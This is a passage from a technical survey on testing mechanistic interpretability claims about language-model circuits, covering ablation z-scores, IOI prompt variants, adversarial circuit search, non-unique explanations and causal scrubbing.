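| OLMo 1B, artificial sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 |
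| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 | −0.2 | −3.0 |

The first four groups passed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP sub-networks. Its row covers the 637 examples on which the algorithm had found the group. The heads' grouping was clearer than in any of ten random divisions of the data, but ablating them improved the model's predictions, so good evidence that heads act together doesn't show that the model needs them.

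Very large z-scores should be interpreted cautiously. In OLMo, ablation raised the loss more on the artificial sequences than on natural text, but the z-score was only 1.8 on the artificial sequences and 36.4 on natural text, because the results for the random sets varied much less on natural text. A standard deviation estimated from only five values is also imprecise. If the random results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation on natural text corresponds to z-scores from about 13 to 61. With five controls, a z-score of 1.8 corresponds to a one-sided p-value between 5% and 10%.

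Xu describes layer matching only for the artificial sequences. On natural text, the OLMo group lies entirely in the first two layers and the Pythia group in the first four, so part of their advantage over random heads may come from being in early layers.

For the Pythia group on natural text, the loss barely rose but the correct token's logit fell by 3.00. Xu attributes this to later layers making up for the lost heads, and recommends the correct token's logit as the main score. There is a simpler explanation for most of the gap. The loss is

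loss = ln Σᵥ exp(z(v)) − z(y)

where z(v) is the logit of token v and y is the correct token. If z(y) falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Most of the drop was therefore shared across the vocabulary, which doesn't affect the model's predictions. Accuracy did fall, from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads matter, but the z-score of −52.5 greatly exaggerates how much. A logit difference would have cancelled the shared drop.

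OLMo's result on the artificial sequences is also weak because the intact model was right only 1.0% of the time. The test shows that the heads affect the model's output, but not that they perform a task the model can do.

Xu also used matched controls to test whether a head's attention pattern shows that the model depends on that head. Early in Pythia's training, a group of heads attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to a random one, but ablating them did no damage. In OLMo, heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet do so early in training, but ablating them at that point lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than ablating random heads.

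### Prompts on which the IOI algorithm should fail

New prompts can also test an explanation. Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm for IOI removes any name that occurs twice, so it gives no answer when both names are repeated.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by adding the sentence "Mary was happy" to the middle of IOI prompts, so that "Mary" and "John" each appear twice. In a further version they also added "Mary sat on a bench". They measured the average logit difference between the right name, still "Mary", and the wrong one:

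| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model still favored the right name on average, but less strongly. The circuit was almost always right, even though the algorithm it supposedly implements doesn't work on these prompts.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the test isolates the circuit. The circuit includes its duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", because only that name repeats in ordinary IOI prompts. The test therefore ablates these heads at the second "Mary", so the circuit can't detect that "Mary" is repeated and always suppresses "John". They call this "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject, "John". The full model detects both repetitions, so it could suppress either name.

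To find the heads affected, they compared each head's attention in the two settings:

functional faithfulness = attention to a token in the circuit / attention to the same token in the full model

A functional faithfulness of 1 means that the head attends to the token equally in the circuit and the full model. Suppose an S-inhibition head gives the second "John" and the second "Mary" 40% of its attention each in the full model, but 80% and 10% in the circuit. Its functional faithfulness is 2 for "John" and 0.25 for "Mary". Similarly, head 8.6 attended about equally to the two names in the full model, but its attention to "John" roughly doubled in the circuit. The difference began at duplicate-token head 3.0 and passed through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9.

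S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 mostly attended to "John" even in the full model, which may explain why the model still does fairly well. Head 2.2 also favours whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

This ratio can show that a circuit's heads attend to different tokens than they do in the full model, even when the circuit gives the right answer. But it becomes unstable when the full model's attention to a token is low and, like any attention score, it doesn't measure what the head writes.

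Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for each additional "Mary". With these connections, the circuit's logit differences fell to 1.62 and 0.97, or 77% and 79% of the full model's. This is much closer to the model when "Mary" appears three times, but only slightly closer when it appears twice, where the circuit goes from 0.60 above the model to 0.50 below it. The original list of heads therefore fit the new prompts well, but the list of positions where they work did not.

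### Searching for the worst prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searches for prompts on which a circuit fails badly and tries to find out how common they are. It covers the known circuits for IOI, Python documentation and choosing a later year. Using resample ablation, it measures the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's on each prompt, then examines the prompts with the highest values. The paper also suggests using worst-case scores in the search for circuits, which might produce more robust ones.

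This kind of search can only find failures that occur in the prompts it tests. If a circuit fails on 0.1% of prompts, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no failures about 37% of the time. When a random sample of 1,000 contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%.

The highest divergence also tends to rise as the sample grows, so two circuits' worst cases are comparable only if the samples are the same size. High percentiles, such as the divergence that only 1% of prompts exceed, are more stable.

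Resample ablation can itself create extreme values, because an unlucky replacement prompt may disrupt the circuit more than usual. Repeating the test on the worst prompts with several replacements would show whether the original prompt or the replacement caused the extreme value.

### Different explanations for the same behaviour

Even if a circuit matches the model on every possible input, other circuits might match it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in multilayer perceptrons that had learned simple logical functions. These networks have no attention heads, and they were small enough for the researchers to examine every candidate explanation.

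Researchers can try to explain a network by isolating a circuit and then interpreting it, or by proposing an algorithm and then searching for it in the network. Neither approach gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm could fit different parts of it.

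Two different algorithms can give the same output for every input. For example, the function "exclusive or" is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", and outputs 1 if either is true.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Output of both algorithms |
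|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No score based on outputs can distinguish the algorithms, because the outputs never differ. Only the intermediate values do.

It's unclear how often this happens with attention heads in large models, because nobody can list every candidate. But when Nam and colleagues repeated their runs on Llama 3 models, their learned gates selected different sufficient sets of heads, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria.

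### What causal scrubbing requires

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test claims about intermediate values. The researcher first states what each component computes. If the claim is right, a component's activation on one input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input for which that computation gives the same result. The test makes such swaps throughout the model:

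1. For each component in the explanation, choose another input on which its claimed value is the same, and use its activation from there.
2. Apply the same rule to the components that feed into it.
3. For any component that the explanation treats as irrelevant, use its activation from a random input.
4. Compare the model's score with its normal score.

Suppose a network computes "exclusive or" with the second algorithm, but a researcher claims that one of its units computes "A or B" when it really computes "B without A". According to the claim, the unit has the same value for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so swapping its activation between them should not change the output. But the unit's value is 1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 0). The swap therefore changes the output on (0, 1) from 1 to 0, which shows that the claim is wrong.

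The same reasoning applies to the IOI circuit. Suppose a researcher claims that the S-inhibition heads signal only the position of the repeated name. Then swapping their outputs between sentences with different names shouldn't change the logit difference, as long as the repeated name is in the same position. But Wang and colleagues found, by inverting the signals, that the name signal also contributed to the logit difference, so the swap should change it. If the swap reduced the name signal to zero, the logit difference would fall from about 3.3 to 2.3. A keep-only test wouldn't detect the error in the claim, because it leaves both signals in place.

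A vague explanation can easily pass causal scrubbing. If a researcher claims only that every component depends on the entire input, no two different inputs are interchangeable, so the test swaps no activations between them and the score stays the same. The result is informative only if the explanation is specific enough to allow many swaps.
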